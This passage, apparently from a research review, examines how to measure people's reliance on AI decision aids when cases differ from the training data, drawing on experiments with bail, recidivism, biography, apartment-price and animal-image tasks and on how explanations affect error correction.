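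The results differ again when measured by absolute accuracy. In ICPSR, participants were significantly less accurate on shifted cases in every condition except the one that practised with interactive explanations and then decided alone. In COMPAS only the unaided group was significantly less accurate, and in BIOS no group was. Liu and colleagues put these figures in an appendix because they consider it misleading to compare accuracies without allowing for the AI's baseline. That is reasonable for measuring what people add to the AI. But a defendant is affected by how often the decision is wrong, and a team that closes the gap with the AI because the AI has become less accurate may be wrong more often than it was on familiar cases.

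Whether team gains shrink out of distribution depends on what the team is compared with. Compared with the AI alone, they did not shrink in this experiment. Teams were less accurate than the AI on familiar cases, and the gap narrowed or closed on shifted ones. Compared with the person alone, the gain probably does shrink for BIOS, but the recidivism tasks don't support the claim because advice made no detectable difference there to begin with. If a gain means complementary performance, where the team beats both the person and the AI alone, there was none on familiar cases to shrink.

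### Measures that do not move with the AI's accuracy

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of whether people relied on an AI appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the share of all studies that report overreliance or underreliance is probably smaller. Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on which measures to use. They classified the experiments by measure, protocol, subject area and participants, among other things, but not by whether the test cases resembled the AI's training data.

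The choice of measure matters a lot for shifted cases because some measures change whenever the AI's accuracy does. The next table applies several measures to the illustrative team, which follows 80% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice throughout.

| Measure (%) | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy | 64.2 | 57.5 |
| Decisions that agree with the AI | 76.8 | 75.5 |
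| Overreliance, as a share of all cases | 22.1 | 31.5 |
| Underreliance, as a share of all cases | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Wrong advice followed, as a share of wrong advice | 70 | 70 |
| Right advice overridden, as a share of right advice | 20 | 20 |

Overreliance would rise by almost half on shifted cases if it were calculated as a share of all cases, but the same decisions would show no change if it were calculated as a share of the cases with wrong advice. Only the second calculation shows whether people responded differently to wrong advice.

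How often people agree with the AI overall is a poor measure of the team's accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right on two-thirds of its predictions and people who follow two-thirds of them. The team is always right if people override only the wrong predictions, but right just a third of the time if they override only correct ones.

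Twenty of the 22 experiments collected an answer before the advice as well as after it. Only cases on which the first answer differs from the advice can reveal reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, and two measures are restricted to such cases. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions, which come from Max Schemmer and colleagues:

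- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right. It is the share of them on which the person ends up with the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong. It is the share of them on which the person's final answer is still right.

These measures separate what people know from how they respond to advice. Suppose people face a two-way choice, never abandon an answer that the AI shares, and first answer correctly on 60% of the cases with right advice and 50% of those with wrong advice. If their relative AI reliance is 50% and their relative self-reliance is 60%, they will follow 80% of right advice (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) and 70% of wrong advice (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), as in the example. If the shifted cases are harder, and the first answer is right on only 40% of those with wrong advice,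 people will follow 76% of the wrong advice (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), although they defend a right answer as often as before. If an experiment asked for an answer only once, researchers would see more overreliance but could not tell why.

For numerical answers such as prices, the corresponding measure is the *weight of advice*, which is how far people move from their first answer divided by the distance from that answer to the advice. Someone who first says 300, sees a prediction of 400 and settles on 350 has a weight of 0.5. The appendix to the review prints this fraction with the numerator and denominator swapped.

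Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also measure how much a team could have achieved. Their lower reference point is the accuracy of the person or the AI alone, whichever is higher. Their upper one is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and always chooses the answer more likely to be right. They then calculate the best score possible for someone who, when the person and the AI disagree, sides with the AI exactly as often as the participants did. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lower point is 60%, the upper point 70%, the best score at the participants' rate 69%, and their actual score 62%. The participants gained 2 of the 10 possible points. They lost 1 by siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and 7 by siding with it on the wrong cases.

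Guo and colleagues analyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from the US law school admission test. Teams did better than either the person or the AI alone. People followed the AI somewhat more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from people's answers.

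A researcher comparing familiar and shifted cases should calculate both reference points separately for each kind, because the lower one may switch between the AI and the unaided person. In ICPSR, it is the AI on familiar cases and the unaided person on shifted ones. The upper reference point shows whether people had any opportunity to help on the shifted cases. The method requires first answers, which Liu and colleagues did not collect.

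Luck can also produce what looks like complementary performance, more often when the AI is less accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the chance that a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong will still beat the AI over ten decisions. For someone who overrides one prediction in ten, the chance is 30% if the AI is right on seven of the ten and 40% if it is right on six. The number of participants who beat the AI will therefore tend to be higher on shifted cases, even if none of them can tell right advice from wrong. Averages over many participants, with confidence intervals, are a safer measure.

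A paper that compares the two kinds of case should give these figures for each:

- the accuracy of unaided people, of the AI and of the team, with the AI scored on the same cases as the team
- the gain over each baseline, and the change in each gain from familiar to shifted cases, all with confidence intervals
- the share of right advice and the share of wrong advice that people followed, with the number of decisions behind each
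- with more than two possible answers, the share of overrides of wrong advice that landed on the right one
- if people answered before seeing the advice, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows the value of splitting results by whether the advice was right. Adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If accuracy improves because people follow all advice more often, the size of the gain depends on how often the AI is right. For example, if people making a two-way choice follow both right and wrong advice 5 percentage points more often, the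 team's accuracy rises by 1.8 points when the AI is right 68.4% of the time, as on the familiar ICPSR cases, and by 0.5 points when it is right 55.0% of the time, as on the shifted ones.

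## How to tell whether people override the aid more on shifted cases

People who notice that an aid is less reliable on shifted cases should override it more often there. But overrides can also increase when nobody has noticed, so a higher count alone doesn't show that people have detected the drop in reliability. Extra overrides also help only when the advice is wrong.

### More overrides or better ones

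Suppose a participant grows wary of the aid whenever a defendant is young but cannot tell which of its predictions are wrong. She overrides ten more predictions in every 100, in effect at random. On the shifted cases in ICPSR, the bail dataset, the AI is right 55% of the time, so on average those ten overrides correct 4.5 wrong predictions and replace 5.5 right ones with errors. She has noticed the shift, but her overrides make her slightly less accurate. When there are only two options, overriding at random increases accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than half the time.

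Researchers therefore need to know how many overrides fall on wrong advice. Many papers do not report this directly, but for two-way choices it follows from two figures that they often do report, the override rate and the gain over the AI. The override rate is the wrong predictions overridden plus the right predictions overridden, and the gain over the AI is the first number minus the second. So, per 100 cases,

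wrong predictions overridden = (overrides + gain over the AI) / 2

right predictions overridden = (overrides − gain over the AI) / 2

A team that overrides 20 predictions in 100 and is 4 points less accurate than the AI has corrected 8 wrong predictions and replaced 12 correct ones with errors. The same arithmetic applies to changes between familiar and shifted cases. If overrides rise by 10 per 100 and the team's accuracy relative to the AI's rises by 10 points, all the extra overrides fell on wrong advice. If relative accuracy does not change, half of the extra overrides fell on wrong advice.

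### Agreement with the AI fell in two tasks out of three

Liu and colleagues measured agreement, the share of cases on which a person's answer matches the AI's prediction. When people saw the advice, each disagreement counts as an override. In both recidivism tasks, agreement was about 10 percentage points lower on shifted cases than on familiar ones. For the BIOS biographies, agreement was higher on shifted cases, by less than 4 points and usually by less than 2.

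The table shows the number of conditions in which agreement changed significantly from familiar to shifted cases. It groups the six conditions by whether people could see the AI's advice when they decided, with three conditions in each group.

| Task | Agreement with | No visible advice (3 conditions) | Visible advice (3 conditions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | All predictions | Lower in 3 | Lower in 3 |
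| ICPSR | Right predictions | Lower in 2 | Lower in 3 |
| ICPSR | Wrong predictions | Lower in 3 | Lower in 3 |
| COMPAS | All predictions | Lower in 3 | Lower in 1 |
| COMPAS | Right predictions | No change | No change |
| COMPAS | Wrong predictions | Lower in 2 | Lower in 1 |
| BIOS | All predictions | No change | Higher in 1 |
| BIOS | Right predictions | Higher in 3 | Higher in 2 |
| BIOS | Wrong predictions | Different in 1 | No change |

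In the recidivism tasks, people were also better at telling right predictions from wrong ones on shifted defendants. On familiar defendants, they tended to agree with wrong predictions slightly more often than with right ones. On shifted defendants, they agreed significantly more often with right predictions in three of the six ICPSR conditions and, by the main text's count, four of the six COMPAS conditions. In BIOS, they agreed more often with right predictions on both kinds of case. The gap was close to 20 points, and in some conditions it was 30 to 40 points on the short biographies.

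Liu and colleagues conclude that in the recidivism tasks people "seem to recognize" that the AI is more likely to be wrong on shifted cases. On their account, the team closed the gap to the AI in ICPSR mainly because people followed wrong advice less often, and in BIOS mainly because they followed right advice more often. They suggest that recidivism is hard to predict but people can at least spot obvious mistakes, while with biographies people are more confident in their own judgement and the team does better because they overrule fewer correct predictions.

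### The same drop without any advice

Participants in the None/None condition never saw any advice, so their "agreement" is only the rate at which their own answers matched the AI's hidden predictions. In ICPSR, this rate still fell significantly on shifted cases, as it did in every other condition. The fall in None/None cannot be due to participants recognising that the AI's advice was less reliable.

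The extra disagreements of this unaided group were also on cases the aid got wrong. The next table applies the formulas above to ICPSR. Both the gain for people with static explanations and the fall in agreement are approximate, because the gain relies partly on figures that Schoeffer and colleagues inferred from the published results, and Liu and colleagues describe the fall only as about 10 points.

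| Change from familiar to shifted, per 100 ICPSR cases | People who never saw advice | People who saw advice with static explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the AI | about +10 | about +10 |
| Gain over the AI | +8.4 | about +6.5 |
| Disagreements where the AI was wrong | about +9 | about +8 |
| Disagreements where the AI was right | about +1 | about +2 |

In both groups, nearly all the extra disagreements fell on wrong predictions. If agreement had dropped by only 6 points, the bottom row would be close to zero for both groups, and the pattern would be the same. Part of this pattern is because the AI makes more errors on the shifted cases, 45 per 100 compared with about 32, so there are more wrong predictions to disagree with. But the people who saw the advice were no better at directing their extra disagreements at wrong predictions than the people who did not.

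Agreement can fall on shifted cases even if nobody is reacting to the AI. One reason is that two judges who both become less accurate will usually agree less. If the person and the AI judged each case independently, their accuracies would lead them to agree on 54.0% of familiar ICPSR cases and 50.6% of shifted ones. Actual agreement was much higher, because both look at the same attributes and draw similar conclusions from them. On shifted cases, those conclusions can also differ more. An AI trained on no teenage defendants may treat a 19-year-old with no record as a safe release, while a person who thinks teenagers are unreliable predicts a missed court date and would do so without seeing the AI's prediction.

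The COMPAS results fit the authors' reading less well. Overall agreement fell significantly in all three conditions where people saw no advice while deciding, but in only one of the three where they did. If people were reacting to unreliable advice, the drop should be clearest where they could see the advice. Agreement with wrong predictions fell significantly in three COMPAS conditions, two of them without visible advice. The improvement in separating right from wrong predictions follows the same pattern. Across the two recidivism tasks, people agreed significantly more with right predictions than with wrong ones on shifted cases in seven conditions, five of them without visible advice.

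On BIOS, agreement with right predictions also rose on short biographies in the None/None condition, where participants saw no AI advice. Agreeing with a right prediction in that condition just means giving the right answer, so unaided participants gave more right answers on short biographies than on long ones. This casts doubt here too on Liu and colleagues' explanation, which is that people may turn to the AI for short biographies because the text is too short for a confident answer.

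In ICPSR, agreement with correct predictions fell significantly on shifted cases in every condition except None/None, which is some evidence that contact with the AI mattered. But in two of the other five conditions, people saw the AI's predictions and explanations only during practice. Practice may have taught them the AI's way of judging familiar defendants, which would raise their agreement on those cases without making them suspicious of predictions about younger ones. Also, a significant fall in five groups and a non-significant one in the sixth does not establish that the sixth differed from the rest.

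People's comments while they work are another kind of evidence. Before the main experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 15 participants, recruited through university mailing lists, to think aloud as they judged cases with the AI's help. Participants tended to disagree with the AI when its explanation went against their intuition. One thought drug offences were too minor to suggest that a defendant would break the terms of release. Others fixed on a few patterns they had learned from earlier examples and rejected predictions that did not fit them. People can override the AI for either reason without considering whether a case resembles the training data.

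### Isolating the effect of the advice

To test whether people discount the aid more on shifted cases, researchers have to compare a group that sees the advice with a group that judges the same kinds of case without it. The effect of showing the advice is how much more often the first group's answers match the aid's than the second group's do. If people trust the aid less on shifted cases, this effect should be smaller there.

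Even this comparison needs care, because advice can change a person's answer only when they would otherwise have disagreed with the advice. Here are invented figures for cases the AI gets wrong.

| Agreement with wrong predictions (%) | Familiar | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Advice hidden | 70 | 60 |
| Advice shown, people equally receptive to it | 80 | 73.3 |
| Advice shown, people discount it on shifted cases | 80 | 66 |

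In the middle row, the advice persuades a third of the people who would otherwise have disagreed with the aid, on both familiar cases (10 of 30) and shifted ones (13.3 of 40). Agreement is still 6.7 points lower on shifted cases, and a researcher who looked only at people with advice might wrongly take this as a sign that they had noticed something different about those cases. A researcher who subtracted the hidden row from the middle one would find that advice raised agreement by 10 points on familiar cases and 13.3 on shifted ones, and would wrongly conclude that people seem to trust the aid more where it is less reliable.

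A better measure is the share of disagreements that the advice removes:

(agreement with advice shown − agreement with advice hidden) / (100 − agreement with advice hidden)

In the middle row, this is a third for both familiar and shifted cases. In the bottom row, it is a third on familiar cases but only 15% on shifted ones, which would indicate real discounting. The formula assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. Researchers should calculate the result separately for right and wrong predictions. People who can recognise errors on shifted cases will give way to wrong advice less often there but to right advice about as often as on familiar cases, while people who are merely wary will give way less often to both.

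The experiment by Liu and colleagues already contains suitable comparison groups. People in Static/None and Static/Static had the same practice, and the groups differ only in whether people could see the advice and its explanation during the 20 decisions. Interactive/None is the comparison for the other two groups with advice. None/None is less suitable because people in it practised on only two examples without the AI, while everyone else practised on five or six with it. When the AI's ICPSR predictions were wrong, each group made roughly 680 decisions about familiar cases and 970 about shifted ones. If those decisions were independent, a test comparing the effect of advice on familiar and shifted cases could detect a difference of about 6 percentage points. The paper does not report this test.

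The paper reports that advice still misled people on shifted cases. In BIOS, all three groups that saw advice agreed with wrong predictions on short biographies significantly more often than all three groups that did not. In ICPSR, all three groups with advice agreed with wrong predictions about young defendants more often than the unaided group and the Interactive/None group. The COMPAS results are similar, except for the group that practised with interactive explanations and then had static ones. If people recognised the shift, this did not stop wrong advice from misleading them, but it remains unclear whether advice misled them less than on familiar cases.

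Experiments that collect an answer both before and after the advice can measure its effect within each person, without a separate group.

### Too little adjustment when the cases are mixed

When an AI's predictions are numerical, researchers can measure how far people adjust them as well as whether people reject them. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira, Balakrishnan and Tong studied these adjustments in *Warnings and Endorsements* (accepted at *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management* by July 2025). They expected people to adjust predictions too similarly for inliers, which are typical of the training data, and outliers, which are not.

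To see how this produces errors, suppose an AI undervalues ordinary flats by $10,000 and unusually large flats by $50,000. One group of people appraises only ordinary flats, another appraises only unusually large ones, and a third appraises a mixture.

| Thousands of dollars | Adjustment needed | Adjustment by people who see one kind | Adjustment by people who see both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flat | +10 | +18 | +30 |
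| Large flat | +50 | +42 | +30 |
| Average distance from the best prediction | | 8 | 20 |

People who see only one kind of flat can apply the same adjustment every time and do fairly well. When people see both kinds, they settle on an adjustment in between, which is too much for the ordinary flats and too little for the large ones. Their average distance from the best prediction is 20 instead of 8.

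Participants who faced a mixture of inliers and outliers deviated from the optimal prediction by 143% to 176% more than participants who faced only one kind. The groups that saw only one kind show how well people adjust when they do not have to tell cases apart. Without them, a large error on outliers could mean only that outliers are hard to predict. In a second experiment, warning participants that a case was an outlier reduced the deviation by an average of 35%, which suggests that people could adjust more but had not been telling the cases apart well enough.

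This result is consistent with people responding somewhat to a shift. If people in the flat example had added $28,000 to ordinary flats and $32,000 to large ones, they would have adjusted more on the shifted cases, as they should, but still missed the best prediction by $18,000 on average. If researchers checked only whether people adjust more on shifted cases, they would count that as success. They also need a standard for how much more people should adjust, and they can use the best prediction for this.

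Someone who learns from outliers that the AI's predictions are too low may also start to raise its predictions on familiar cases, even when they need little correction. An experiment that scores only the outliers would miss the resulting errors, and it might even record an improvement if the person raised every prediction by the same large amount. People seem to have a similar difficulty when their own knowledge varies from case to case. *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI*, from INFORMS, an association for operations research, describes experiments in which people trusted an AI too much when they had valuable information of their own and too little when they did not, which raised prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

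### People who know about the shift

A participant who follows bad advice on a shifted case may not have noticed the shift, or may have noticed it and not known what to do about it. Experiments on people who know about the shift, such as Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!*, help to separate these explanations. If informed people follow as much wrong advice on shifted cases as uninformed people do, lack of information is not the main problem. If they follow less wrong advice but just as much right advice, they already knew enough to correct the AI and only needed to know about the shift. If they follow less of both, the information has made them more cautious but no better at spotting errors.

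Training is a more general remedy, since nobody can announce every shift in advance. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) tried to change how people rely on models by teaching them about machine learning. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), He, Bharos and Gadiraju propose a more practical exercise. They ask people to debug an AI system, in the hope that examining its performance critically will help them judge when to trust its advice.

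Any study of such training needs to include familiar cases as a control, and right advice as well as wrong, because lessons about an AI's weaknesses could make people override all advice more often. Suppose training lowers the share of advice that people follow from 80% to 70%, for both right and wrong advice and on both kinds of ICPSR case. A researcher who looked only at wrong advice on shifted cases would report that overreliance had fallen by 10 percentage points, even though accuracy had fallen by 1 point on the shifted cases and by 3.7 points on the familiar ones.

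### When the AI has no category for the case

On some shifted cases, people can see for themselves whether the aid is right. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, told participants that an image classifier could recognise cats and dogs but no other animals. Each round showed 15 pictures with the classifier's labels for 18 seconds, and people could change any label to "cat", "dog" or "other". After a tutorial and two practice rounds, they did five rounds for money, starting with a $5 bonus and losing 25 cents for every picture whose final label was wrong.

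Five labels in each round were wrong. For half the participants, the errors were all on cats and dogs, the categories the classifier had learned. For the other half, they were all on other small mammals, such as squirrels, which the classifier could not label correctly. In both groups, every error had a yellow border, which indicated low confidence, while high-confidence predictions had a green border.

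| | Errors on cats and dogs | Errors on other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected per round, out of 5 | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Average time to correct an error (seconds) | 9.65 | 9.10 |

The 130 participants whose data Harris and colleagues analysed corrected errors on the untrained animals faster than errors within the trained categories, but they corrected a smaller share of them (85% versus 91%). The researchers had expected people to correct these errors both faster and more often. They suggest that participants became complacent because the classifier had flagged every unfamiliar animal for them, or that they gave up some accuracy for speed. They also warn that the difference in corrections is small and could be due to chance.

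People who saw errors on animals the classifier hadn't been trained on seemed to understand those errors better than people who saw errors on cats and dogs. They rated the classifier's workings as clearer, and several wrote that it did well with cats and dogs but not with anything else. The other group had to guess at causes such as lighting, camera angle or breed. Better understanding did not lead to more corrections. The groups also did not differ significantly in how well they thought the classifier performed or in how willing they were to rely on it.

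We can learn little from the experiment about whether people notice a shift by themselves, because participants knew which animals the classifier had learned and a yellow border marked every error. Participants could have done well by looking only at the borders, as some reported doing, although others said they checked every picture because they did not trust the classifier. Aids in use may give no such signal. As Harris and colleagues explain, a conventional classifier can report high confidence even when it labels a squirrel. Putting green borders around some of the squirrels would test whether people catch errors that the aid does not flag.

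It also measures performance only by the number of errors corrected, which shows how often people overrode wrong labels but not how often they overrode right ones. Participants lost money for each label they wrongly changed, so the researchers had the data to count these changes too. Without that count, we cannot tell whether the group with cat and dog errors was better at finding mistakes or just changed more labels.

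### Other reasons to override

People may also override an aid for reasons unrelated to whether the case resembles its training data. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people with little feedback on a model's accuracy judge it by whether it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. A participant who is sure about teenagers may therefore trust the aid less when its prediction differs from hers, without considering what data it was trained on. She may be right to do so, but she would react the same way if she were wrong about teenagers and the aid were right.

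This habit can also distort an experiment in which each person judges both kinds of case. If the aid contradicts people on the shifted cases, they may lose trust in it and override it more on the familiar ones too. The difference in override rates would then shrink, even though the shifted cases had caused the loss of trust. Researchers can check for this by giving some participants only familiar cases, as *Warnings and Endorsements* did, and comparing their overrides with those of people who saw a mixture.

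*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the quality of their own information. The experiment did not separate familiar from shifted cases, but its result suggests a check for experiments that do. If people override the aid more on shifted cases, researchers should check whether they were also more confident in their own answers on those cases, by asking for a confidence rating before showing the advice.

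Agarwal and colleagues also found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. An aid that is wrongly confident about a shifted case could therefore discourage people from looking closely when they most need to. The override rate alone can't reveal this, because it counts a person who barely reads the file and follows the aid the same as one who reads it carefully and agrees. Recording how long people spend on each case would help tell them apart.

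### Why the experiments disagree

The three experiments with detailed results on both familiar and shifted cases seem to conflict. In the recidivism tasks of Liu and colleagues, people disagreed with the AI more on shifted cases, and mostly where it was wrong. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, people adjusted too little for the difference between the two kinds of case, and in the experiment by Harris and colleagues, they corrected slightly fewer errors on the unfamiliar animals. The published results don't compare the effect of advice on familiar and shifted cases separately for right and wrong advice, so none of the experiments establishes that people override selectively because they recognise a shift.

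Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what people could know about the cases. People can see a defendant's age on the screen, and most already have opinions about teenagers. A short biography gives little hint that the classifier will struggle with it. Anyone who looks at a squirrel labelled as a cat can see the mistake, so participants who left the label alone probably ran out of time or overlooked the picture. Adjusting for an outlier is harder because people have to realise that the case is unusual and work out how far off the AI will be.

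Experiments that ask for yes-or-no answers miss small changes in trust. A judge who trusts the aid a little less for a 19-year-old may still follow its prediction, because her doubt is not strong enough to reverse the decision. If she were asked for a number, she could express the same doubt by adjusting the aid's prediction slightly. Experiments that ask for numbers can therefore detect the change and also show whether it was too small.

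## How to test whether explanations help people notice the shift

Designers often add explanations to an aid, hoping people will spot its mistakes. Most explanations describe how the aid reached its prediction, but that calculation can look the same for a shifted case as for a familiar one. Whether an explanation can reveal a shift therefore depends on what it contains.

### What an explanation would have to reveal

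A hypothetical bail aid scores risk by adding 0.9 points for each past failure to appear and 0.2 for each prior arrest, then subtracting 0.01 for each year of age. The developers fitted these weights to data on defendants aged 25 or over. Age lowers a 40-year-old's score by 0.40 points and a 19-year-old's by 0.19, so a display that highlights influential attributes would shade age faintly for both. The weight on age is the same for both defendants and doesn't show that the developers had no data on anyone under 25.

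A person could still catch the error by learning that the case is unlike the training data, for instance from a note that the youngest defendant in the data was 25. The person could also find a fault in the aid's reasoning. Someone who believes that teenagers often miss court dates may notice how little weight the aid gives age, without knowing anything about the training data. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) draws on a distinction between how a model makes its decisions and how the decision should be made. Highlighted attributes show only how the model decides, so people have to rely on their own knowledge of how the decision should be made, and that knowledge has to be correct.

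A test needs two groups who see the same advice on the same cases, one with the explanation and one without. The familiar cases and the shifted cases should each include some right advice and some wrong advice. If the explanation reveals the shift, the group that sees it should follow less of the wrong advice than the other group, especially on shifted cases, and about as much of the right advice. No published experiment discussed here has all these features. The apartment-price experiments come closest, but they mainly lack unusual apartments that the model priced well.

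### One bedroom, three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more with a model's help. The last two had odd layouts. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet.

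Some participants saw the number by which the model multiplied each feature, while others saw only which features it used and what it predicted. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers built both versions to give the same rounded predictions for every test apartment except the one with two bathrooms. Differences in participants' behaviour therefore come from how the researchers presented the model.

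The two-feature model worked like this:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment is $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the prediction would be $816,000. Anyone who could see the model's internals could work out that the two extra bathrooms had added $700,000 to the predicted price of a small apartment.

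People who saw the internals stayed closer to the inflated price, although the researchers had expected them to be better at correcting such errors. The next table gives the effect for the three-bathroom apartment, which appeared in all four experiments. A positive figure means that people who saw the internals corrected the price less. The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants differ from one another, and are approximate values calculated from the published test statistics.

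| Experiment | People compared | Effect of seeing the internals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.19 | 0.06 to 0.31 |
| 2: prices divided by ten | 598 | 0.34 | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| 3: own price first | 802 | 0.01 | −0.13 to 0.15 |
| 4: no warning message | 397 | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.56 |
| 4: with warning message | 403 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

These effects are small. The difference was about $37,000 on a prediction of $1.5 million in experiment 1, and about $6,700 on a prediction of $150,000 in experiment 2.

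The result also depends on the measure. For the two-bathroom apartment in experiment 1, seeing the model's internals made no detectable difference to how far people moved from its prediction, but people who saw them made clearly larger errors against the actual sale price, by 0.36 standard deviations. One possible reason is that the researchers measured distance from the prediction without regard to direction, so raising an inflated price counted the same as lowering it. In experiment 4 they took direction into account.

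The two-bathroom apartment was real and had sold for $649,000, so it also allows a comparison with people who had no model. On the ten ordinary apartments, people with a model made smaller errors than people without one, by about 1.1 standard deviations (a positive gain over the person), but larger errors than the model alone (a negative gain over the AI). On the two-bathroom apartment, which the model overpriced by roughly half a million dollars, people with a model were more accurate than the model alone (a positive gain over the AI) but less accurate than people without one, by about 0.6 standard deviations (a negative gain over the person).

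### Overload or anchoring?

In experiment 3, people priced all twelve apartments on their own, then saw the model and revised their prices. Seeing the model's internals no longer detectably changed how much they corrected the prices of the odd apartments. Chance could explain why this result differs from experiment 1's, but it is less likely to explain why it differs from the first two experiments combined.

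Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. One is *information overload*, meaning that the numbers on the screen may distract people from the apartment itself, so they miss the odd layout. In experiment 3, people had already looked at every apartment without the numbers. The other is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a figure already in view. In experiments 1 and 2, people guessed the model's prediction before seeing it, and their guess stayed on the screen while they set their own price. People who could see the internals of the two-feature model guessed its predictions more accurately, which for an overpriced apartment probably meant a higher guess. In experiment 3, people saw their own first price instead of a guess.

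Experiment 4 also left out the guess, and half of its 800 participants saw a red message above each odd apartment with a request to consider its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the internals still corrected the price less, so anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation. With the message, this difference disappeared. People who saw the message also corrected the odd prices more overall, by about a third of a standard deviation.

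This fits the overload account, because the message draws attention to the layout, which people may otherwise miss. But if numbers distract people, eight should distract them more than two. In experiments 1 and 2, the group that saw only two numbers gave the average price closest to the inflated prediction. Anchoring may have added to the effect in this group, since they were the best at guessing what the model would predict.

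A third possibility is that a visible formula makes a price look justified. Three bathrooms at $350,000 each add up to a large sum, and a person may accept it without asking whether the rule makes sense for such a small apartment. The message would help against this too. Researchers could test this possibility by asking people afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had. If people who saw the internals remember all three and accepted the price anyway, distraction was not the cause.

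The experiment with the message shows that people can act on a warning, and *Warnings and Endorsements* shows the same for outlier warnings on other numerical predictions. The experiment does not test whether people notice a shift by themselves. The message appeared only on apartments that the model had overpriced, so the experiment cannot show whether a warning would make people reject good predictions about unusual apartments.

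An easier remedy may be to ask people for their own answer before they see the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest this, along with hiding the model's internals until a person asks for them. The results of Experiment 3 are consistent with the idea, but the experiment did not compare people who answered first with people who did not, and it differed from the first two experiments in other ways, including a shorter training phase.

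### Changing the case and watching the prediction

With a static explanation, people have to work out for themselves what the aid would have predicted for a slightly different case. The interactive explanations of Liu and colleagues let people test this. In the recidivism tasks, people could change any attribute of a defendant with sliders, buttons and lists, and see whether the prediction changed. For example, someone judging a 19-year-old could set the age to 40, so the tool could in principle reveal that youth didn't affect the prediction. A table next to the controls listed the weight of each attribute. In BIOS, people could delete words from a biography.

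People with interactive explanations were not significantly more accurate than people with static ones in any of the three tasks, on familiar or shifted cases, nor did they follow significantly less wrong advice. In ICPSR, the group that had interactive explanations throughout agreed with more wrong predictions than any other group on both kinds of case, but the difference from the group with static explanations throughout was not significant. On wrong predictions about young defendants, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is roughly 4 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit or harm. The experiment also had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

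In both recidivism tasks, participants who had interactive explanations throughout were nevertheless significantly more likely to call the AI's help useful than those who had static explanations throughout. There was no significant difference in BIOS. Researchers who had asked only for opinions would have concluded that the interactive explanations were an improvement.

In an exit survey, Liu and colleagues asked people in the recidivism tasks which three attributes had influenced their predictions most. In the ICPSR task, people who had used interactive explanations named age and type of offence more often, and prior convictions less often, than people who had only static ones. In the COMPAS task, they named race and sex more often and the severity of the charge less often. The researchers are concerned that interactive explanations may reinforce human biases, but they call the finding preliminary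 and note that race is among the stronger predictors in the COMPAS data.

The age result in ICPSR may have another explanation. Age separated familiar from shifted cases, so people who paid attention to it were focusing on the right attribute. They may have gained nothing from this because the tool did not show which ages the AI had learned from. A person could move the slider from 40 to 19 without seeing any sign that the AI had no data at the lower end.

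Some people also did not know what to do with the tool. In the pilot study with 15 participants, people either left it alone or played with it at length. One of them said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The researchers then added an animated example before the main experiment. They propose that future tools automatically suggest what to change and show how similar a case is to the training data.

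### Looking for a shortcut nobody has mentioned

An AI can also fail on shifted cases because it has learned a shortcut, such as the hip fracture model's reliance on which scanner took the X-ray. If an explanation exposed the shortcut, people could anticipate errors at a hospital with different scanners. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined whether explanations expose shortcuts when users don't know what to look for.

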